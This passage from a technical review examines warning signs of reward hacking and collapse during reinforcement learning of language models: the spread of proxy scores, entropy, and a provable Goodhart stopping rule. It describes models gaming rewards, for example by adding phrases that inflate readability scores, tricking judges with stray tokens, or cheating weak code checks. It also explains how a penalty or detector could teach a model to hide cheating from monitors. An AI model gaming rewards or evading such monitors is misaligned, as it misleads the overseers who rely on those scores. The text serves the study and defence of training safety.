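| 5% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.40 |

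The standard deviation passes 0.6 when the exploit reaches 5.3% of sentences, peaks at 50%, and falls below 0.6 again at 94.7%. A growing spread therefore marks the period when only some sentences have the exploit. Once every sentence has it, the spread returns to its starting value, so somebody who looks only at late checkpoints could see a normal spread in completely spoiled text.

The formula also shows why the spread might give an earlier warning than the average. At an exploit share of 5%, the average has moved by only 0.1, while the standard deviation has grown by almost half. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the effect of a rare exploit, relative to sampling noise, is about D/(√2·s) times as large in the variance as in the average, or 3.5 times here. Training is also meant to move the average.

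The advantage disappears for exploits that resemble ordinary text. At D = 1, the standard deviation does not reach the warning level of 0.6 until 28% of sentences carry the exploit, and below D = 0.89 it never does. On the logarithmic accessibility scale, a difference of 0.89 means that words are about 2.4 times as common or as rare as usual, so an exploit can change the vocabulary noticeably without ever triggering the warning.

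With trailing phrases, the spread across sentences stays high instead of fading, because a summary normally needs only one such phrase. Even if every eight-sentence summary gains "All rights reserved." as a ninth sentence, the phrase makes up only a ninth of all sentences, and with D = 2 the standard deviation is 0.75.

However, the warning may come late. The phrase reaches 5.3% of sentences only when about 45% of the summaries end with it. If the phrase contained a very rare word such as "PsycINFO" and differed from ordinary sentences by 4, about 10% of the summaries would be enough. If it differed by less than 1.4, the standard deviation would stay below 0.6 even if every summary ended with it.

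A count of unusual outputs can keep rising after an exploit passes 50% of outputs, when the spread falls, provided that "unusual" keeps a fixed meaning. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares a reward model's internal representation of each new output with the distribution for the supervised starting model. It then measures the share of outputs with a p-value below a level such as 0.01. This share can rise to 100% as the exploit becomes more common, because each output is always compared with the starting model rather than with other outputs from the same checkpoint. The method still works only if the exploit is visible in the representation.

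### Damage that leaves the spread unchanged

An exploit that changes every sentence's score by the same amount doesn't alter the spread, because adding a constant to a set of numbers doesn't change their variance. In a human example that could work this way, a designer of US tax forms described replacing "self-employment tax" with "S.E. tax" to improve a document's readability score (Riddell and Igarashi, 2021, *Varieties of Plain Language*). The abbreviation saves 12 letters but doesn't make the text clearer. If every sentence of a text had twenty words and contained the term once, abbreviating it throughout would lower the ARI by 2.8 grades without changing the spread across sentences.

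Outputs reduced to one sentence, as in the ARI pilot runs, have no spread across sentences. If a monitoring program records this as zero and averages over outputs, the average spread falls, when the warning sign is a rise. For example, if the ordinary spread is 0.4 and half of the outputs shrink to one sentence, the average drops to 0.2. A separate count of sentences per output would detect the shortening immediately.

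Averaging the spread within each document can also hide a few bad documents. Suppose five of 100 equally long documents consist entirely of exploit sentences. Because every sentence in those five has the exploit, their spread is still the usual 0.4, and so is the average over all 100. Pooling the sentences from all 100 documents gives a spread of 0.59. If only half the sentences in each of the five have the exploit, the spread within each is 1.08, but the average rises only to 0.43.

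Counting the documents with a measured spread above 0.6 would reveal the half-spoiled ones, though short texts produce some false alarms by chance. If sentence scores are independent and normally distributed, about 3% of harmless eight-sentence documents with a true spread of 0.4 would exceed that threshold. That is five or six documents in a validation set of 200, so the count is evidence of spoiled documents only when it rises well above six.

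### Shorter sentences and other harmless causes

Short sentences raise the spread for a purely statistical reason. A sentence's score is the average of its words, and averages over fewer words vary more. If word accessibility has a standard deviation of 2 and the words are independent, the average over n words has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a sentence's proxy score is the average of its word scores, and those word scores are independent with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of sentence scores is 0.45 for 20-word sentences and 0.63 for 10-word sentences. A model that only splits long sentences in two, with no loss of quality, could therefore set off an alarm at 0.6. Word scores in real text are not independent, because technical terms cluster. With an average correlation of just 0.05 between words in the same sentence, the two figures rise to 0.62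 and 0.76, but short sentences still vary more.

This confound is serious for readability training because shorter sentences are one of its aims. It probably does not explain the whole surge in Wang and colleagues' runs. At their best model's reported checkpoint, the average sentence had shortened from 20.6 words to 17.7, which in the independent case would raise the standard deviation only from 0.44 to 0.48. But sentences may have become much shorter during the surge, and the paper does not report their lengths for that period.

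A researcher could correct for sentence length by shuffling the words of each output among its sentences, keeping every sentence's length the same, and comparing the spread before and after. Shorter sentences widen the spread in both cases. A phrase made of several unusual words widens it more before the shuffle, because shuffling scatters those words among the other sentences. The difference between the two spreads is therefore a better sign of odd sentences than the raw spread.

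Good plain writing can also contain isolated rare words, so an alarm based on the spread could flag a helpful definition as an exploit. Riddell and Igarashi, whose measure of word difficulty Wang and colleagues adapted, give the example of a guide to shipping goods overseas. The guide should mention that a list of goods is called a "bill of lading" because readers will meet the term, even though "lading" is extremely rare. In a ten-word sentence, replacing one word of accessibility 12 with one of accessibility 4 lowers the average accessibility by 0.8.

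Riddell and Igarashi published the whole distribution of word difficulty and sentence length for each document rather than averages. A histogram of proxy scores would also help in deciding when to stop training. A phrase repeated in many outputs should appear as a narrow spike away from the main body, whereas shorter sentences widen the main body.

In the mixture formula, variety in the prompts can produce the same spread as an exploit. If half of a batch concerns cell biology and half concerns education, and the average sentence scores in the two halves differ by 1, the formula with p = 0.5 and D = 1 gives a standard deviation of 0.64. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns of a related error in comparing AI agents. Pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between task averages as differences between the agents' configurations.

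Using the same prompts at every checkpoint and comparing each prompt's score with its own earlier score solves this problem. If Wang and colleagues calculated the spread on their fixed validation set, a changing mix of subjects cannot explain the surge. Drawing several samples for each prompt would also help separate differences between prompts from inconsistency on one prompt. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes this distinction by repeating each task over many trials.

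### What a stopping rule has to assume

Stopping training when the spread grows makes sense if exploits appear unevenly, they shift the measured score before they do serious damage, and someone can rule out harmless causes of the growth. Whether each assumption holds can depend on the training set-up.

There is good evidence that exploits arrive unevenly across prompts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model on mathematical problems, with another language model's verdict as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The untrained model wrote this kind of response only 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers planted 14 such patterns in its fine-tuning data. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, and in none of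 the runs on easy problems.

The group normalisation in GRPO offers an explanation. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of roughly 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so the update reinforces it strongly. The unevenness did not last, because the successful pattern usually came to fill most of each group. In some runs another pattern later replaced it, which leaves the spread unchanged if the two exploits have the same score.

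Uneven arrival does not make the spread a useful warning if the exploit is already common at the start. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models using a weaker model to grade their answers against lists of criteria, and had a panel of stronger models check the grades. In the medical runs, about 39% of the newly credited criteria were wrongly credited at first, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points over training. If the share of sentences with an exploit rose in the same way, from 39% to 64%, p(1 − p) would fall only from 0.24 to 0.23, so the spread would give no warning of the increase.

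Whether exploits shift the score depends on which score one measures. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports on 325 coding runs in which a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that the model could cheat. A program that compiles and cheats successfully earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct one, so D is zero between them. Cheating can therefore replace correct work without changing the spread of the reward.

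If cheating replaces failure instead, the spread changes exactly as it would in honest learning. Suppose all programs compile and the share with full marks rises from 20% to 50%. The standard deviation of the reward rises from 1.2 to 1.5, whether the additional full marks come from real solutions or from cheating. A stopping rule for such a task would need another feature that distinguishes cheating, such as the length or content of the code. One can test a candidate feature by labelling a few hundred outputs by hand and measuring D directly.

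Lead time depends on how quickly the exploit spreads. Suppose the damage becomes serious once half of the sentences contain the exploit. With the earlier numbers, if the odds of the exploit double every 10 training steps, it takes about 42 steps to go from the warning at 5.3% to 50%. If the odds double every two steps, it takes about eight. Lyu and colleagues evaluated their models every 10 steps and counted an exploit as established only after a rise of at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. On that schedule, the faster exploit would pass 50% before the second evaluation.

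Deng and colleagues define the onset of widespread cheating as the point when half of the outputs cheat. Under the mixture formula, the spread also peaks at that point, so a rule that waited for the peak would give no lead time by that definition. Runs with identical settings reached the onset at different steps, so the lead time seen in one run may not be available in the next.

Supporting the claim that the spread rises before the damage would require runs in which the start of the exploit is known and a held-out measure tracks quality throughout. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built a suitable environment by adding known biases to the reward, so that one can find the step at which a model begins to exploit them. The coding runs of Deng and colleagues would also be useful, because every output is labelled as correct,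 cheating or neither. With either set, one could fix a stopping rule in advance and count how many steps before or after the damage it triggers.

Ruling out other causes of a growing spread also requires control runs. For example, an experimenter could train a model on good human examples of shorter sentences, with no reward to exploit, and measure how often the spread passes the warning level to estimate the rate of false alarms.

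Even then, the spread could not establish by itself that quality had fallen. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit of this kind for panels of automated judges, and the argument is simpler for a single score. Write the score r as quality q plus error e. For any function h of the output,

$$r \;=\; q + e \;=\; (q+h) + (e-h)$$

Better quality and a larger error in an output's favour can produce the same score, so someone who sees only scores can't tell which is responsible. The same holds for anything calculated from the scores, including their spread. Telling the two apart takes either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how exploits behave. When the spread grows, it is therefore sensible to read some of the unusual outputs before deciding whether to stop.

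### When the alarm becomes part of the reward

Under the mixture formula, a model penalised for spread, as Wang and colleagues tried, could lower s² + p(1 − p)D² by dropping the exploit or making its sentences more uniform. It could also reduce D. For example, it could end its summaries with a phrase of average accessibility, which would shorten the average sentence just as much as "All rights reserved." and be harder to notice.

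A model could even lower the spread by using the exploit more. The slope of the variance with respect to the exploit's share is

$$\frac{\partial \operatorname{Var}(a)}{\partial p} \;=\; (1-2p)\,D^2$$

which is positive below 50% and negative above it. A penalty on the spread therefore discourages a rare exploit and encourages a common one. Trailing phrases that make up at most a ninth of the sentences stay on the safe side of this line, but an exploit that can occur in any sentence may not.

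If the penalty works in any of the unintended ways, the warning sign does not appear even though the text is getting worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an "adversarial tension" in monitoring a model during training, and Deng and colleagues warn that building a cheating detector into the reward can teach a model to hide its cheating.

The count of unusual outputs has the same problem. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* adds a penalty based on the same internal representation it uses to detect outliers, and reports that the outlier count then stays low throughout training. The penalty may well prevent exploits, but one would expect it to keep the count low even if it did not. Judging the outputs without using this representation would provide better evidence.

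A spread penalty can also fail by having little effect on training. According to *What Broke & Why*, when a GRPO reward is the sum of several parts, training tends to follow whichever part varies most. A penalty that is nearly the same for every sample does little to favour one over another.

Using the spread only to choose a checkpoint puts much less optimisation pressure on it, because the model receives no updates that favour a low spread. Some pressure remains when a researcher picks the best of many candidates. For a score whose errors have thin tails, Afrin and Shihab show that the highest score among K candidates overstates that candidate's quality on average by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the error, apart from any constant bias. If the same reasoning applies to checkpoints, choosing the one with the lowest spread out of 20 could make it look better than it is by up to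 2.4 standard deviations. Setting a fixed warning level before the run avoids most of this selection effect.

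## Training runs in which the spread falls before the damage

In the readability runs, the warning sign was a growing spread across sentences. Several studies of language-model agents, which act over several turns and read the result of each action before choosing the next, report a shrinking spread instead. Repeated attempts at the same task earned increasingly similar rewards, and the run later failed. Most of these runs ended in reward collapse, a fall in the training reward itself. The readability models suffered quality collapse while their score improved, so a warning sign for one kind of failure may not work for the other.

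### Attempts that become alike

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play simple games. In Bandit, the model chooses between two options whose names hint at how risky they are. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes into place, and some wrong pushes can't be undone. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a grid where its moves sometimes slip. Each round of training used 8 starting positions, with 16 attempts at each.

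Performance often improved at first and then collapsed. In Bandit, early answers reasoned in varied ways about what the names might mean, while later ones repeated a fixed phrasing. The team calls this failure the Echo Trap. To find early signs of it, they tracked the standard deviation of the reward across attempts, the average reward and the size of the gradient. This table's timings for the spread and the average come from PPO runs.

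| Task | Spread across attempts | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point near step 70 | Peaks near step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Falls near step 10 | Falls near step 10 | Step 110 |

Frozen Lake gives the strongest support for using a drop in spread as an alarm, because the spread dropped 50 steps before the collapse, when performance was close to its best. In Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point at step 70, but nobody could have known that at the time, and stopping there would have missed 50 steps of further improvement. In Sokoban, there was no lead time.

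Wang and colleagues describe the falling spread as an early sign of convergence, meaning the model is settling into one way of behaving. The spread would also fall if the model settled on a good strategy. The paper doesn't report how often the spread fell in runs that stayed healthy, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

The reward in these games is mainly task success, so the table records reward collapse. The model's reasoning may also have deteriorated in ways the reward couldn't measure. Over 200 steps, its written reasoning shrank from 66 tokens to 18 in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban, and the team found incoherent or invented reasoning in attempts that still earned high rewards. For someone who wants sound reasoning, task success is only a proxy. The team tracked the length of the reasoning but not its soundness, so we can't tell from their data whether the spread gave any warning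 of this possible decline.

The researchers also used the spread to choose training data. At each step they ranked the starting positions by how much the scores varied across attempts, and trained only on the most variable ones. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. Compared with the timings, this is better evidence that attempts with similar scores contribute to the failure. The filter also complicates monitoring, because it keeps only the positions with the highest spread. A useful alarm would have to measure the spread before filtering.

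### Why identical rewards teach nothing

Because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's mean, a group in which every attempt earns the same reward has no effect on the update. Suppose that attempts either succeed or fail, each succeeding with probability p independently of the others. A group of G attempts is then unanimous with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of 16 answers, the chance that all get the same score is about 1 in 33,000 at a success rate of 50%, 19% at 90% and 85% at 99%. The figures for 10% and 1% are the same as those for 90% and 99%. With only two possible scores, the mixture formula gives a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This falls from 0.5 to 0.3 whether the success rate rises from 50% to 90% or drops to 10%. A falling spread can therefore mean that the model now succeeds almost every time or that it fails almost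 every time, and the average reward shows which has happened.

A lack of spread can also raise a false alarm in a run that is still learning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition mathematics. About 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss, and Verma had already written the order to kill the run, but the model was learning steadily from the steps on which some attempts succeeded. In an earlier project, Verma had waited through 156 steps of zero reward on a task that the starting model could not do at all, and the model learned nothing. The healthy run differed in having a minority of groups with both successful and failed attempts, which an average over all groups could easily hide.

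The *RAGEN* timings come from PPO, which computes advantages using a value function instead of comparing attempts within a group. If all attempts at a task have the same outcome, a well-trained value function predicts it and the advantages shrink, though not exactly to zero.

Vanishing advantages stop a model from learning, but a working model gets worse only if something else changes it, such as a KL penalty, a formatting penalty or noise. GRPO can also magnify a very small difference in reward, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts that earn 0, 0, 0 and 1 have advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. If the last attempt earns only 0.001, the advantages are almost the same.

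### How a small bonus took over

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a bonus that did this. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, with at most 50 actions per attempt. Success earned 10 points and failure earned none. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, including its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus was the change in that score:

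$$r_t \;=\; \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel and the bonuses add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ_0). This total is at most 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success, so it appears too small to do harm.

But it can dominate when every attempt in a group fails. Write sᵢ for attempt i's total change in prediction score. If we leave out a small penalty for invalid actions, the attempt's reward is λsᵢ and its advantage is

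$$A_i \;=\; \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} \;=\; \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Because the coefficient λ cancels, a smaller bonus produces the same update as long as it still accounts for most of the spread within the group. In the experiments, the program pooled the individual steps of all attempts in a group and normalised up to 200 scores together, and the advantages reached about 5 to 9. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changed the size of the advantages, and the run still collapsed.

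The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34% at step 25, fell steadily from about step 45 and was zero from step 85. By then the agent predicted every observation correctly and used all 50 actions without finishing a task. Wang replayed a smaller collapsed model and found that it visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made far fewer invalid actions than the healthy model. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that acts to avoid surprise does not stay in a dark room.

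The evidence for the cause is strong because Wang changed one part of the method at a time. Without the division by the standard deviation, the agent with the bonus reached 51.6% success, about the same as an ordinary GRPO run with no bonus (49.5%). Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but that agent reached only 39.6%.

This failure has features of both kinds of collapse. Prediction accuracy rose to 100% while success fell to zero, which is a collapse in quality if accuracy is treated as a proxy for competence. But the training reward also included 10 points for each success, so the total reward collapsed too. Someone watching the total would have noticed the failure without a special alarm, but later.

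The share of groups in which every attempt failed rose to 100%, which left no spread in the reward for success. But the prediction scores behind the bonus kept varying as long as the agent moved around, and GRPO amplified that variation. This was dangerous because the main reward no longer varied. Wang suggests monitoring how much of the total spread comes from each part of the reward, but did not log this during the runs.

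### An alarm with three conditions

The alarm that Wang did test makes no use of the spread of the reward. It fires once a run has met three conditions:

- The entropy of the model's next-token choices has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95.
- The average attempt has lasted at least 95% of the maximum length, or 47.5 of the 50 actions in ALFWorld.

The rule uses the run's history because the conditions tend to appear one after another. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, fixed them, and then applied the rule once to 14 others. It detected all three collapses among them, with lead times of 73, 53 and 13 steps. These runs used the same type of task and bonus and differed mainly in group size or the bonus coefficient, yet the lead times varied more than fivefold.

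The lead times end at the first validation test of a lasting period with a success rate of 6.5% or less, by which point most of the damage has happened. In the 4-billion-parameter run above, complete failure came 40 steps after the decline started. Wang puts the typical lead over the start of the decline at 15 to 30 steps, but it must have been shorter than 13 steps in the run with a 13-step lead over the collapse.

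Timing matters because no collapsed agent recovered. After the collapse, Wang tried training for another 120 steps, reducing the bonus to zero, and removing the division by the standard deviation. Early stopping could have saved a usable agent from this run, but training without the bonus from the start would have produced a better one. This run peaked at 34%, while the matching agent with no bonus scored 42.9% at the end of training, in a fuller evaluation.

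Among the 11 runs that stayed healthy, the alarm fired once, on an agent that earned its bonus by reporting confidence. In the later, fuller evaluation, that agent's success rate was 38.6%, compared with an average of 44.1% for three runs without a bonus. The alarm may have detected real harm, or the difference may be noise, so Wang counts at most one false alarm.

These counts are too small to establish reliable rates. At 95% confidence, one false alarm in 11 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 41%, and three detections out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%. Two of the healthy runs had also helped inspire the rule, so they were not independent tests. Wang acknowledges that one healthy run is missing from the list but does not justify the omission, and did not apply the rule to several later collapses.

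The alarm is also specific to this failure. When Wang taught an 8-billion-parameter model to predict observations through a separate training loss instead of a bonus, two of three runs collapsed. In the collapsed run that Wang examined closely, attempts did not lengthen to the maximum, so the third condition could not detect the collapse.

### Entropy can fall or rise

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

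$$H \;=\; -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a token with 99% probability and a single alternative have an entropy of 0.06. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes successful choices more probable. In *RAGEN*, entropy fell steadily during successful learning on Frozen Lake with GRPO, while rapid rises or erratic changes in entropy often accompanied collapse on the other two games.

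A fall in entropy is a poor warning sign by itself. Wang found three healthy runs in which entropy fell very low. In one, it dipped to 0.095 while the agent was doing well, and in another it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. In the runs that did collapse, entropy rose again afterwards, to between 0.39 and 0.52, but the agents still could not do the tasks.

In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the opposite change, a sharp rise in entropy as the reward collapsed. They trained two models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as checked answers to mathematical problems. The rise occurred in all four combinations of model and dataset they examined.

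They define a collapse at step t as a fall in reward to below half its value at t within the next 50 gradient steps, with the reward staying below that level for at least 10 consecutive steps. If the reward is 0.6 at step 200, for example, it must drop below 0.3 by step 250 and stay there for at least 10 steps. By this definition, the collapses began at about steps 160, 200, 360 and 600. The definition works for labelling finished runs, but it cannot serve as an alarm because it depends on what happens after step t.

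The team also intervened on entropy by estimating how much each token's update would raise or lower it and discarding the updates that would raise it most. This kept training stable for the length of the experiment in all four settings. When they also discarded the updates that would lower entropy, training collapsed earlier than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on the MATH-500 problems, it collapsed at roughly step 250 instead of 500. Since removing more updates brought the collapse forward, the benefit of the original filter cannot come simply from training less.

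YSS and colleagues make a good case that rising entropy contributes to this kind of reward collapse, but they don't establish it as an early warning. They chose training settings known to lead to collapse, and they report neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate. The finding may also not carry over to readability training. If a model put steadily more probability on a trick that raised its readability score, its entropy might fall throughout training.

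### A reward that climbed while accuracy fell

Verma's book describes a run closer to the readability case, in which a 4-billion-parameter agent learned to answer questions with a search tool. The reward had a term for correct answers, a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. The agent could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

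By step 1000 the training score, which served as the proxy, had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Verma writes that the reward was still rising at step 1302, but the accompanying timeline lists a collapse at that step, with outputs running into the length limit. Doubling the limit did not help, and the collapse returned at step 1416. The run may have gone from over-optimisation to reward collapse.

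Accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points, which is large if both figures come from the same evaluation. But Verma also reports two evaluations of a single checkpoint of the search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, that averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this 7.7-point difference, which is larger than the fall in this run. The timeline also omits the spread of the reward, so it is unclear from this case whether a change in spread would have revealed the problem.

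Verma recommends monitoring five things during training: entropy, the average and spread of the reward, KL divergence from the starting model, gradient size, and the rate of formatting errors. In Verma's experience, these give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Verma suggests limits of entropy below 0.10 for about 10 consecutive steps and KL divergence of about 0.5, but calls them starting points and advises readers to measure their own. The suggested limits come from one author's runs, and Verma does not report how often they gave false alarms.

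The book also recommends reading the reward together with the share of unanimous groups and a held-out score. If the reward is flat and most groups are unanimous, it suggests changing the data or the reward when the held-out score is also flat, and continuing when that score is improving. If the reward climbs while the held-out score falls, Verma advises stopping, since the held-out score can reveal the problem even if the spread has not changed.

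### What each direction means

The spread across sentences and the spread across samples can move in opposite directions in the same run. Suppose a model learns to end every summary with "All rights reserved." The phrase widens the spread across sentences within each summary. But because every sample for an abstract now ends the same way, the samples may score more alike than before. A rise or fall in spread is therefore informative only if we also know which spread was measured and how the reward changed during the run.

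| Change | Course of the reward | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wider spread across sentences | Improving | An exploit in some sentences, or a harmless change of style |
| Narrower spread across samples | High | Mastery, or a fixed habit that may fail later |
| Narrower spread across samples | Low | Nearly every attempt fails, and a small bonus may take over |
| Slowly falling entropy | Improving | Usually ordinary learning |
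| Sharply rising entropy | Falling | Reward collapse in progress |

Numerical thresholds carry over between tasks even less well than the direction of change in spread. The readability team's warning level of 0.6 applies to a logarithmic scale of word frequency. If a task scores failure as 0 and success as 1, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so an alarm at 0.6 would never fire. If success scores 10, as in Wang's experiments, the standard deviation passes 0.6 when only 0.4% of attempts succeed.

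Whether a run exceeds a KL limit depends on the unit of measurement. The readability runs had a target divergence of 8 nats per summary, far above a limit of 0.5. For a summary of about 135 tokens, that is roughly 0.06 nats per token, far below the same limit.

The healthy range of entropy varies between runs, even though the units are the same. Verma's floor of 0.10 might have stopped training two of Wang's agents while they were doing well or about to improve. It would also miss a collapse in which entropy only rises.

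Comparing each measurement with its value early in the same run would remove some of these differences in scale, but the lead time would still be unpredictable. It ranged from 0 to 50 steps across the games in *RAGEN* and from 13 to 73 steps across Wang's three collapses. To reuse one of these alarms on a new task, a researcher would first need several complete runs of that task, including some that do not collapse.

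## A stopping rule with a proof, and what it costs

The warning levels discussed so far, such as a spread of 0.6 or an entropy of 0.10, came from watching particular runs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead derives a stopping rule from the geometry of training and proves that it prevents over-optimisation, provided that we know roughly how far the proxy reward differs from the true reward, the paper's term for quality. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

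### Policies as points and rewards as directions

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Karwowski and colleagues represent it by its occupancy measure, a list with one number for every pair of state and action. The number records how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is then a weighted sum,

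$$J_R(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where η is the occupancy measure of policy π, and R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s. If we treat the list as coordinates, every policy is a point and every reward is a direction in which training can push that point. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces.

As a made-up example, suppose a model can write a technical summary, a plain one, or a plain one with the sentence "All rights reserved." added. The model makes only one decision, so the occupancy measure is just the probabilities of the three options. These add up to 1, so the possible policies fill a triangle. A readability score gives the options 0, 2 and 3 points, but their quality is 0, 3 and 1, because the added sentence raises the score while making the summary worse.

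Training starts with the options equally likely. The proxy rises fastest per unit of distance when each option's probability changes in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. The policy moves in this direction until it reaches a side of the triangle, where the technical summary has a probability of zero. From there the proxy can rise only if the policy turns and moves along that side, replacing plain summaries with ones that have the extra sentence.

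| Point in training | Technical | Plain | Plain with extra sentence | Proxy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Boundary | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The angle between the two rewards is 60°. Moving straight towards the proxy raises every reward less than 90° away from it, so quality improves at first. After the turn, the policy no longer moves straight towards the proxy and quality may fall, as it does here. In larger problems, the path meets many boundaries and its angle to the proxy widens, so quality becomes more likely to fall the longer training continues.

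### When to stop

Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a move from policy A to policy B. Some reward within θ of the proxy prefers A to B exactly when

$$\frac{J_{1}(\pi_B)-J_{1}(\pi_A)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_B}-\eta^{\pi_A}\rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of policy movement. On the right, MR₁ is the part of the proxy that changing the policy can affect (in the triangle, the three scores minus their average). The double bars denote its size.

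The sine comes from adding two angles. If a step makes an angle α with the proxy, its gain per unit length is cos α times the proxy's size. A step lowers any reward that lies more than 90° from it. The candidate reward furthest from the step is at an angle of α + θ, so the step lowers at least one candidate when α + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when cos α is less than sin θ.

Corollary 1 turns this into a rule for stopping before the first step whose gain per unit of movement is below the threshold. Suppose θ is 30°, the proxy's size is 1, and four successive steps have gains of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 per unit. The threshold is sin 30°, or 0.5, so we take three steps and stop before the fourth. The third step is 53° from the proxy, and adding 30° gives 83°, which is safe. The fourth is 66° from the proxy, and adding 30° gives 96°, so some possible true reward would fall.

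The choice of θ strongly affects when training stops. At 60° the threshold is 0.87, and training stops after one step. At 20° it is 0.34, and the rule permits all four steps. If we assume 20° when the real angle is 30°, the fall that the rule should prevent could still happen.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality in the stopping rule, so implementations should follow the corollary instead. As written, the loop continues only while the gain is at or below the threshold, so in this example it would stop before the first step. The error remains in the 2024 conference version by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, which has the same title.

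The corollary assumes that the gain per unit of movement shrinks as training proceeds. The paper proves this for steepest ascent, the method used in the triangle. If the gain does not shrink steadily, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still prevents a fall.

According to the corollary, the chosen policy also has the highest worst-case true reward of any in the run. This is true in the triangle but can fail with more options, because the possible true reward that starts to fall after the stopping point may not be the one that was lowest there. For example, with four options whose proxy scores are 0, 2, 3 and 4, and θ set to 20°, training slightly past the stopping point raises the worst-case reward by about 1%. The guarantee against a fall in true reward still holds.

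### Why the guarantee costs reward

Suppose that the extra sentence in the triangle example defines a technical term that readers need. The technical summary might then have a quality of 1, the plain summary without the definition 0, and the plain summary with it 3. This true reward is also 60° from the proxy. Quality again starts at 1.33 and reaches 1.80 at the boundary, but then climbs to 3.00.

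The proxy scores are identical in the two cases, so a rule that uses only the proxy must make the same decision in both. Stopping at the boundary prevents a fall from 1.80 to 1.00 in the first case but also prevents a rise from 1.80 to 3.00 in the second. If the cases were equally likely, training to the end would give an average quality of 2.00, compared with 1.80 for stopping. The guarantee is useful only when a fall would be considerably worse than a missed improvement.

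The rule is even more pessimistic on larger problems. Karwowski and colleagues explain that just past the stopping point, almost surely only one of the possible true rewards falls, while most of the others rise. They recommend the method when avoiding over-optimisation is essential.

### Results in small artificial environments

The team tested the rule on simulated decision problems small enough to solve almost exactly. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, including one type with a cliff along the bottom edge. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random connections. For each problem, the team generated two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They calculated policies for each proxy, starting with nearly random behaviour and reducing the randomness in stages.

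This produced 30,400 data points, each combining a problem, a proxy and one of two methods for controlling the randomness. In 19.3% of them, the true reward fell from an earlier peak. In a separate set of random problems, falls tended to be larger at wider angles, as expected from the geometry, although the correlation was only 0.29.

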